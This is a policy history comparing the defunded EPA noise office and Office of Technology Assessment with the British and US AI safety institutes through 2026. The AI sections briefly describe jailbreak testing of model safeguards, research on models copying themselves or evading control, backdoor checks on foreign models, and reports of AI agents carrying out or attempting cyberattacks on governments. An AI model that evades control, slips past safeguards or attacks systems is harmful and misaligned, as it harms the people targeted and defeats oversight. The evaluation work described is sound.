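
The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 also required the EPA to set up an Office of Noise Abatement and Control and to recommend further legislation within a year. In 1972 Congress passed the Noise Control Act and created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise its members on science and technology. Congress stopped funding the noise office in the early 1980s and OTA in 1995, but it never repealed the Noise Control Act or the law that created OTA.

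### Repeal and loss of funding

A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it, which normally takes a vote in both chambers and the president's signature. An appropriation usually lasts one year, so a program's supporters have to win its funding again each year, and opponents can cut off that funding by keeping it out of the next spending bill.

An agency can still have legal duties after it loses the money to perform them. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court held that spending decisions do not repeal a legal requirement unless Congress clearly intends them to. When CEQ shrank in the 1980s, other agencies kept writing impact statements, but nobody took over most of the noise office's work.

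### How noise became a federal subject

Noise never had much of a movement behind it. The law professor Shapiro (1992), in *The Dormant Noise Control Act and Options to Abate Noise Pollution*, explains that campaigners could not show that noise killed people, and they had no burning river and no Rachel Carson. Hundreds of kinds of machines make noise, so there was no obvious industry to blame. Still, in a 1973 federal housing survey of 60,000 people, 34% reported street noise in their neighborhood, and 18% of those disliked it enough to want to move. But a highway or an airport disturbs mainly the people next to it, while many others benefit. Noise is therefore a better example than dirty air of Downs's idea of a problem that hurts a minority.

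Much of the support for the 1972 law came from industry. Railroads, trucking companies and vehicle manufacturers worried about conflicting state and local rules and wanted federal preemption. The EPA made the health argument, telling Congress that 34 million people were exposed outside work to noise that could damage their hearing.

The Act required the EPA to limit noise from railroads, interstate trucks and any new product it identified as a major source. It also made the agency responsible for product labels, research and coordinating other agencies' work on noise. Citizens could sue to enforce the limits. Once the EPA had regulated a product, states could not set a different limit for new models, though they could still restrict when and where people used them. For trains and interstate trucks, states needed the EPA's permission to depart from the federal rules.

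The Noise Control Act lacked two central parts of the Clean Air Act amendments. It set no national targets for noise where people live, and it did not require states to write plans for meeting such targets. Shapiro thinks the missing targets hurt the program politically, because air quality standards regularly remind the public of the harm from pollution and of progress against it. The industries that supported the noise law had no reason to ask for such targets.

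### What the noise office produced

In 1974 the office published the levels it considered safe: an average of 75 decibels over an eight-hour day to protect hearing, and 55 decibels outdoors to avoid annoyance and interference with conversation. It then had to propose a limit for each major source within 18 months of identifying it, and finish the rule six months later. The office identified ten products and got this far with them:

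| Stage reached | Products |
|---|---|
| Final limit | Portable air compressors, motorcycles, trucks, garbage truck compactors |
| Proposed limit | Buses, tractors |
| No proposal | Pavement breakers, lawn mowers, rock drills, truck refrigeration units |

It also finished five rules for railroads and one for trucking companies. Its rules were usually late, often by years. The railroads' trade association sued over the delays, and the EPA missed the resulting court deadline by more than two years.

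Shapiro blames technical difficulty most, then a lack of money and support within the EPA. In 1975, EPA administrator Russell Train told the White House budget office that he was holding the noise program to "a low level of growth". Douglas Costle, who later ran the agency, left the bus rule unsigned for more than a year. One of the noise office's lawyers recalled that colleagues looked down on him for being "stuck" with noise.

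The office did better at helping local governments, a job it received only in 1978, under the Quiet Communities Act. In 1979 it gave 15 states grants of $31,000 to $65,000 each. It trained about 4,000 state and local officials, and 20 states used its model noise law. These officials might have organized to support the office, but it had only about three years to win them over.

### The decision to end its funding

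In early 1981, the White House budget office told the director of the noise office that funding for the noise office would end and that this was not negotiable. Lower-level EPA officials then persuaded the budget office to allow about $1 million a year for enforcing existing rules. The EPA's managers turned the money down, which Shapiro finds consistent with Gorsuch's approach to the rest of the agency.

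The EPA gave Congress three reasons for closing the office: the federal budget was tight, the benefits of noise control were "highly localized", and states and cities could do the work themselves.

The argument that noise is a local matter was strongest for garbage trucks. The EPA's 1979 rule limited the noise of their compactors, and the agency expected it to benefit almost 20 million people. But how much a truck disturbs people depends on when and where it runs, which a city can control with a curfew. A review group in Jimmy Carter's White House opposed a national rule for this reason, so the objection did not come only from Reagan's side. The director of the national association of noise control officials told Congress that quieter compactors would barely help in a quiet neighborhood early in the morning. The columnist James Kilpatrick wrote that the rule "is garbage". Shapiro thinks the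 office might have survived without the rule.

The same argument is weaker for trucks and motorcycles, because manufacturers sell the same models across the country and a city cannot redesign them. Railroads, truckers and carmakers, which had supported the 1972 law, understood this. In 1981 they did not defend the noise office, but they asked Congress to keep federal preemption. Defunding the office suited them better than repealing the law, because repeal would have let states write their own limits again.

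Few others objected at the time. David Hawkins of the Natural Resources Defense Council later said that public apathy had made the office easy to cut. State officials complained afterward, and *A voice to end the government's silence on noise* quotes Oregon's noise manager calling the closure "a disastrous experiment". Shapiro found that of 28 environmental, health and safety laws Congress passed between 1958 and 1980, only the Noise Control Act had lost its funding.

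### A law with almost nobody to carry it out

The EPA was still legally required to regulate the products it had identified. One of its lawyers warned that it could not simply withdraw the identifications, because no evidence suggested that the products had become less harmful. In December 1982 the agency withdrew the identifications anyway, citing reduced tax revenue, and also revoked the garbage truck rule.

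Shapiro considers the EPA's legal justification dubious, but nobody challenged it in court. Six years earlier, the Natural Resources Defense Council had used a similar duty in the Clean Air Act to force the EPA to set a standard for lead. A duty written into law gave the noise program little protection without an organization willing to sue over it.

The remaining limits stayed in force. The Department of Transportation enforces the limits for trains and trucks, but the EPA stopped collecting manufacturers' test reports, so it could no longer tell whether other products complied. It also lacked the money to correct outdated rules. By the early 1990s, studies had found that earplugs gave workers only 8% to 56% of the protection stated on their EPA-required labels. In Boston, railroads used a loophole in the EPA's rules to run commuter engines all night at up to 90 decibels to keep the cars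 warm.

Local noise control also declined. Shapiro estimates that 300 to 400 communities had active programs in 1981 and 50 to 75 about ten years later. The starting figure is uncertain because the EPA counted only 160 local programs in 1981, but even from 160 the total fell by more than half. This is evidence against the claim that local governments could carry on without federal help. It might also mean that many cities did not think noise control was worth paying for with their own money.

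Preemption continued because it needs no staff. States still cannot set their own noise limits for new trucks, motorcycles or other products that the EPA regulates, although the agency has had almost nobody to update the federal limits.

In June 2023, the nonprofit Quiet Communities sued the EPA to revive the program. In its complaint, the group reported just over 200 formal members (Quiet Communities 2023), far fewer than the groups that enforced NEPA and the Clean Air Act had. It alleged that the EPA had produced no noise reports since 1977 and had never updated its 1979 labeling rules for hearing protectors, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Gets Sued Over Lack of Noise Pollution Regulation* (2023). Joe Biden's EPA opposed resuming the work (Reilly 2024, *EPA fights push to regulate noise pollution*), arguing that the end of funding justified halting it (Hammer 2024, *Quiet Communities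 sue EPA over 40 years of noise neglect*).

Judge Jia Cobb ruled in July 2026 that the EPA had unreasonably delayed some of its mandatory duties. Summit Law Group's *Not a Quiet Victory*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, calls the decision a landmark and predicts new studies of noise. Kurtz (2026), in *EPA Noise Control Act Ruling*, was more cautious in August, noting that the court had not yet chosen a remedy and that the ruling created no new limits or funding. The court can order the EPA to carry out those duties, but only Congress can fund a new noise office.

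### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created OTA because it depended on the executive branch for technical advice. The experts who testified about a large program often worked for the agency that wanted to run it. During the 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher said Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. The concerns that had produced the environmental laws also led to OTA. An early version of the bill, from 1967, was meant to identify the "undesirable by-products and side-effects" of new technology before they became established.

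A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Committee chairs and the board could request studies. OTA's staff consulted outside experts and set out the options for Congress without recommending one. Federal agencies had to give OTA information when it asked, but OTA could not make anyone act on its findings.

OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and from 1985 Congress capped its staff at 143, not counting contractors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and technical memoranda. They covered energy, health care, national security and the environment, and some influenced legislation.

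Even supporters complained that the office was slow. A full assessment could take 18 months or more, and Congress sometimes voted before it was finished. Some Republicans also considered OTA biased, especially after it questioned whether Reagan's planned missile shield would work. The Heritage Foundation praised the office's quality controls in 1984 but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the plan. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman who later tried to revive OTA, replied that the office had reached its conclusion because the technology would not work as claimed. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, so Republicans had reason to be suspicious even when a report was sound.

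### Why OTA had few defenders in 1995

Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995 and looked for savings, including in its own budget. Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of that budget in the House, said that OTA had "done a good job" but duplicated the work of others. The Congressional Research Service had science analysts, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) had technical staff, and Congress could commission studies from the National Academy of Sciences. Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, had raised the same complaint in 1979.

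Packard was right that Congress had many advisers, but their work differed from OTA's. GAO mainly audited existing programs, and the Congressional Research Service mostly answered members' questions quickly. The National Academy usually recommended a course of action, while OTA compared several. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed moving most of OTA's analysts to the Congressional Research Service and cutting the cost from $22 million to $15 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee thought the merger would harm the research service. Congress instead provided $3.6 million to close OTA, which shut on 29 September 1995, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*.

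OTA's small circle of users was probably its greatest weakness. It served congressional committees, and some critics said it answered mainly to its own board. The House did not appoint its members to that board in 1995. OTA paid no grants to states and protected no industry from conflicting rules. Its statute let it conduct studies but gave the public no benefit that a person could defend in court. Moderate Republicans helped protect the EPA's budget in 1995, but closing OTA affected few voters directly.

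Like the institutions that lasted, OTA was founded in those years by statute, and both parties had a say on its board. But its early support was much narrower. Large numbers of ordinary people had wanted cleaner air, while OTA's support came mostly from members of Congress and scientists.

### Attempts to bring OTA back

OTA's statute is still in force, so Congress could probably revive the office with an appropriation alone. The Congressional Research Service records several attempts:

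| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Holt's bill to authorize $20 million a year | No action after referral to a subcommittee |
| 2011 and 2014 | Holt's amendments for $2.5 million | Rejected |
| 2016 | Representative Mark Takano's amendment for $2.5 million | Rejected, 179 to 223 |
| 2017 and 2018 | Further amendments from Takano | Rejected |
| 2019 | $6 million in the House spending bill | Left out of the final law |

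The amounts were tiny by federal standards, but the amendments had to take the money from elsewhere, usually from funds for congressional buildings. Many Republicans also still considered OTA biased. The Administrative Conference of the United States, the small advisory agency that commissioned Shapiro's report on noise, also lost its funding in 1995, but Congress revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

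GAO's growth made OTA harder to revive. Congress told GAO to try technology assessment in the early 2000s, which suggests that the existing advisers had not fully replaced OTA. GAO published 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020, and in 2019 it opened a science office that it planned to expand from 49 people to as many as 140. Congress commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration to study lawmakers' need for scientific advice, but the academy did not evaluate restoring OTA because it thought Congress had already chosen GAO to do that work. The argument that OTA would duplicate other advisers' work is therefore stronger now than it was in 1995.

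But GAO's own budget isn't secure. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a proposal to cut it by 49%, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *OTA*, a page from an advocacy group that wants OTA back. A month earlier, 34 House Democrats had asked for $6 million to restart OTA. Late in 2025, Takano's office told Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) that it planned to introduce another bill, but gave no date.

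## The 2023 surge of concern about AI and Britain's institute

Britain created the first AI safety institute in November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. Ministers set it up without a new statute, and it still has none, so it can test unreleased models only if the companies that build them agree. It has never had the power to stop a release. The institute has outlasted the government that founded it, changed its name, and gained staff and money.

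### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. Eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but no leading laboratory paused.

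On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement for people to sign. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Carmakers had fought the deadlines in the Clean Air Act amendments, whereas the leaders of the main AI companies publicly agreed that their technology might be extremely dangerous. The 2023 surge also had no mass event like Earth Day. Researchers, executives and journalists drove it, and the few street protests were small, so it did not produce thousands of local organizers who might have stayed with the issue.

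In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), the policy researcher Anton Leicht describes the period after ChatGPT's release as a policy window that proved too small for safety advocates' ambitions. He thinks this was partly because the window opened before AI systems could do most of the serious harm that advocates warned about, so they had to ask for rules against future dangers. Those rules would have imposed costs immediately and brought benefits later. In 1970, by contrast, people in Los Angeles could already see the smog.

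Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, took advantage of the surge of concern to hold an international summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the site of Britain's wartime codebreaking. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Several governments and companies also agreed that governments should help test such models before and after release. Neither the declaration nor the testing agreement was binding. Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States announced its own institute the same week.

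### Public concern from 2023 to 2026

The best polling on AI comes from the United States, so it is only indirect evidence about British voters. In December 2022, 38% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and by August 2023 this had risen to 52%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten the future of humanity.

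But very few people brought up the subject themselves. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and in 2023 around 1% or less named advancing technology of any kind. The 53% figure for pollution in 1970 is not comparable, because people chose from a list. But polls on pollution later in the 1970s showed a similar gap between open questions and questions that named the subject.

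Concern about AI has not faded since. Pew found that 50% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, almost the same as two years earlier, and an AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. But three years is a short time, and AI has stayed in the news throughout, so these polls cannot show how much concern would last if AI were in the news less.

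### From taskforce to institute

The British institute began as a taskforce. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a team to work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Hogarth wrote that the department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

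The taskforce therefore had to hire quickly from the companies whose work it would examine. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, became chief technology officer. According to the AI Security Institute, as the body is now called, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. On its website, the institute describes its design as "like a startup in the government".

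Ministers turned the taskforce into a permanent institute without legislation, by announcing it and funding it from a department's budget. Creating the EPA had required a reorganization plan that Congress could have rejected.

The government also got access to models without passing a law. In June 2023 Sunak said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised it early or priority access for safety research. But Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet let the institute test models before release. Such testing later became normal for the leading American developers.

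### How the institute tests a model

An evaluation is a set of experiments on what a model can do and how easily someone could misuse it. For a model that might help with hacking or weapons, testers can combine several methods:

- **Questions.** Specialists write difficult questions, keep them private so that developers cannot train on them, and compare the model's answers with those of human experts.
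- **Practical tasks.** The model gets tools, such as a command line, and tries to do something in an isolated computer system, for instance break into a practice network.
- **Studies with people.** Researchers compare how well volunteers do a task with and without the model's help.
- **Attacks on safeguards.** Testers look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's refusal to help with something dangerous.

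The institute built a free software tool, Inspect, to run such tests. A researcher supplies the tasks, specifies how the model may attempt them and chooses how to score the results, so others can repeat the experiment more easily.

The institute published its first results in May 2024, covering five unnamed models. Several answered more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. Several completed hacking exercises meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks.

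A test that finds no dangerous ability is harder to interpret than one that does. If a model breaks into a practice network, the testers know it can. If it fails, they may not have found the right prompt or tools, especially if they had little time before the release.

### What happens after a bad result

When the institute's staff find a weakness, they tell the company, which decides what to do. This often works. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards, and that some had led to engineering fixes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

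In these cases the company had its own reasons to fix the problem. The harder case is when the institute considers a model too dangerous to release and the company disagrees. The institute can warn ministers, but neither the institute nor ministers have a specific power to stop the launch. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, examined this arrangement and concluded that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

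The Office of Technology Assessment had a similar weakness, since it could not make anyone act on its findings. But federal agencies had to give it information when it asked, and AI companies have no such duty to the British institute.

### A new government and a new name

The institute faced its first political test in July 2024, when Labour won the general election. The new government kept the institute, and Leicht wrote in December that Labour seemed to have mostly upheld its predecessor's commitments on AI safety. It must have helped that the institute had never been a partisan project.

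In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. According to ADS Advance's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), Kyle announced a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, including making child sexual abuse images. The institute would no longer "focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle also said its work "won't change", and Hogarth said it had concentrated on security from the start.

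Critics saw the change as a retreat. The Computing article *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* connected it to Britain's refusal the same week to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris. It reported that the institute would drop AI risks, bias and free speech as concerns and turn to cybersecurity and crime.

That reading went too far, because in 2026 the institute still listed research on whether AI systems behave as intended, how people can control them if they do not, and whether they could copy themselves or evade control. However, bias did leave the institute's remit, which was easier to change than the EPA's. A minister removed bias by announcement, whereas Congress would have had to amend a statute to take air pollution away from the EPA.

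### Money, staff and published work

By mid-2026 the institute reported annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, almost twice the institute's reported annual funding (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). In December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, gave the institute's annual funding as £80 million, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

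Metreweli contrasted that sum with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion a year, or about £25,000 for every pound the institute receives. Much of that spending goes to data centers and chips, so the comparison exaggerates the mismatch. It would be fairer to compare the institute's funding with what AI companies spend on testing their own models, but they do not publish consistent figures for that.

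The institute has also published its own research. In a study in *Science*, its researchers and their colleagues had about 77,000 people discuss political issues with AI models. They found that training a model specifically to persuade made it more convincing, but that the changes that increased persuasion also tended to make its claims less accurate. In a later comparison of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Researchers can study downloadable models without any company's permission.

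Senior staff have changed. Leung stepped back from her full-time post at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By late November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, whose names appear on its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Such turnover matters more in a small body that depends on scarce experts than in an agency of thousands.

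### Seventeen days in the autumn of 2026

The weakness of voluntary access became obvious in early September 2026, when Anthropic released a model, Mythos 5.1, without first submitting it to the institute. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit it. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release.

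The next interruption came from the US government. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The stated aim was to secure US systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior US official who justified the request partly by saying "they're American companies".

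The Trump administration reversed its position by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its access to models before release (Stan (2026), *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the report of the hold to the return of access, and conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted.

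On 3 December a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). So the institute regained its working arrangement, but nothing in British law would prevent another interruption.

### The law that has not appeared

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative plans, repeated the aim without naming a bill. In November 2024 Kyle said legislation would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

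Two years later the government had not introduced that legislation. At Labour's conference in the autumn of 2026, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because it lacked the infrastructure and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. A technology lawyer quoted in Breese (2026), *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their work without a license, but that is not a ban on training. It would also do little about models trained abroad.

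By then pressure to legislate was rising again. Breese reports that AI agents built by American companies had carried out or attempted cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Breese also reports that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, accusing AI companies of failing to act responsibly. The Commons committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to require access to models, make companies report incidents, or halt a release. Metreweli called for independent testing to become an established requirement before commercial release, as in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

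On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected mandatory testing. He argued that a British law could do little to restrain the American and Chinese companies that develop nearly all the leading models, and that Britain might lose access to their technology. Andy Burnham's government instead wants an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham has not ruled out acting at home before those talks finish.

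### Whether informality helped

Informality clearly made the institute faster to build. It launched a little over six months after the government announced the taskforce, while a bill could easily have taken longer to draft and pass. Flexible hiring also brought in researchers who could have earned more in industry. Leicht adds that institutes face less organized opposition than regulation does, because companies usually object to particular powers rather than to a government's wish to understand AI.

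The argument about trust is harder to judge. A company may share an unreleased model more readily with researchers who can't fine it, and the institute's access to developers' methods supports this. But companies may also have cooperated to make a binding law seem unnecessary, in which case the prospect of legislation also helped secure their cooperation. Anthropic's decision in September 2026 showed that friendly relations don't guarantee access.

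The same informality leaves the institute exposed, because a prime minister could close it, merge it into another body or change its remit without asking Parliament to repeal anything. A statute would offer less protection in Britain than in the United States, since a government with a Commons majority can normally repeal a law it dislikes, but the government would have to do so openly. A statute could also create duties that a court might enforce against companies or ministers.

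Reynolds has a point about foreign developers. If the US government forbade an American company to share a model, a British law could not make the company hand it over. Britain could only bar the model from its own market, and British businesses would then lose a tool that competitors elsewhere could use. The threat of a ban would be more effective if other countries with large markets made it too, which is a good argument for an international agreement.

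The argument is weaker as a case against having any domestic law. Britain could require companies that sell there to report serious incidents, or give the institute a right to test models already on sale, without delaying any launch. Leicht, who regards the institutes as the main success of the first policy window, thought advocates might have done better to use more of that window to get them funded, written into law and safeguarded.

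## The US institute and its three names

The United States announced an AI safety institute in the same week as Britain. The Commerce Department has run it under three names: the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) from autumn 2026. Like the British institute, it has no statutory basis and can test unreleased models only if their developers agree. It continued under a president who had promised to undo his predecessor's AI policy. But by late 2026 it had a small budget and no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its assessments.

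### Voluntary commitments and an executive order

The institute grew out of promises that AI companies made to Joe Biden's White House in 2023. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, writes that they agreed to let the government test their newest models before release. The tests would mainly cover national security risks, such as help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that could copy themselves without human help. Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that October, and a few days later Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit. Its main job was to design and run the promised tests.

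Reich, a political philosopher who worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025, thinks the companies were easy to persuade because outside testing let them say that someone else had checked their models, and it might help them in court if a model caused a disaster. The institute's staff worried that the public would mistake a test for a guarantee of safety, when the staff had examined only a few specific risks.

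The Commerce Department put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, most of which are voluntary for companies. Congress had not authorized the institute or given it any money, so the department paid for it with what Reich calls "couch change" from its existing budget. Stanford University paid Reich's salary and lent him to the government.

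Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked in the White House, became the institute's director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined in April to lead the technical work. A timeline by the EA Crux Project, an online wiki, dates the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to 29 August 2024. The agreements set out how the institute would get access to models and when the two sides could share results. In November the US and British institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

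### A new president and two new names

According to The National (2026), the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, which it said imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on AI. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The institute stayed open after the revocation, although news reports often say that the order had created it.

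The institute's future remained uncertain for several months. Kelly left, and Reich feared that broad cuts to recently hired federal employees might gut the institute by accident. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute had barely avoided major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting group. Its narrow focus on national security probably helped, because a Republican administration had as much reason as a Democratic one to worry about biological weapons.

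The name in that Axios headline never came into use. On 3 June 2025, five days after the report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety". The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described CAISI as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* quotes Lutnick as saying that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", though the institute had never had the power to impose standards.

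The third name followed an executive order requiring federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), its general page on AI, had its new title by 30 September 2026. News reports were using the name CAISSI by 12 October, so the institute's name probably changed around the end of September.

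### What the new names changed

The table compares the institute's work under Biden with its present mission. The AISI entries come from Reich's description of its work and from goals Kelly set out in 2024. The others come from the mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| Subject | AISI | CAISI and CAISSI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
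| Main purpose | Advance the science of AI safety | Be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research | Replaced |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Risks to test for | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying models | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Narrowed |
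| Guidance | Reducing risks from models, watermarks for AI-generated content | Security guidelines and voluntary industry standards | Watermarks dropped |
| Foreign models | Not a main task | Assess rivals' abilities and look for security flaws, hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence | Added |
| Other countries | Build a network of similar institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensure US dominance of standards | Largely reversed |

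The substantive changes came with the second name in 2025, and the third seems to have changed little besides the wording. NIST (2025), a summary from that June, defines CAISI's role in the same words as the current statement, except that it has "AI" where the current statement has "SI". Nextgov's 2025 account also matches the current statement on voluntary agreements, the three named risks and foreign regulation.

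The institute kept more of its old work than the new wording suggests. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it went on testing models, although people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards so that testers could see what a model could do when it did not refuse. The institute had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the new mission.

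### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the institute, but Burns was out after four days. Two explanations have been reported, and both could be true. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's explanation that it picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July analysis, reports that the White House stepped in, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic.

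The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the institute still had only an acting head, Arvind Raman, who also directs all of NIST.

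Accounts conflict on how much influence the institute had in these months. Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, writes that the White House had made the institute one of its main ways of judging whether a new model was a major advance in hacking or other abilities. Transformer found that the institute played only a marginal part in the year's biggest decisions, which were to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The institute seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but the decision came from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders.

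Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 supports Transformer's view. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It also told them to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Under its terms, none of this permits mandatory licensing. The order requires those agencies to consult NIST's director but, as Axios' *AI+ Government* noted, does not mention the institute. Axios also learned that the institute had to take down its May announcement of new agreements while the White House was working on the order.

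### The last published assessment

A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Members of both parties objected. In a letter to the White House, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked it to let the institute publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the institute had warned businesses about unsafe models through its reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek.

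The institute still published two assessments in July. In one, released on 17 July, CAISI (2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to an OpenAI model released about six months earlier. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop the model from helping with cyberattacks.

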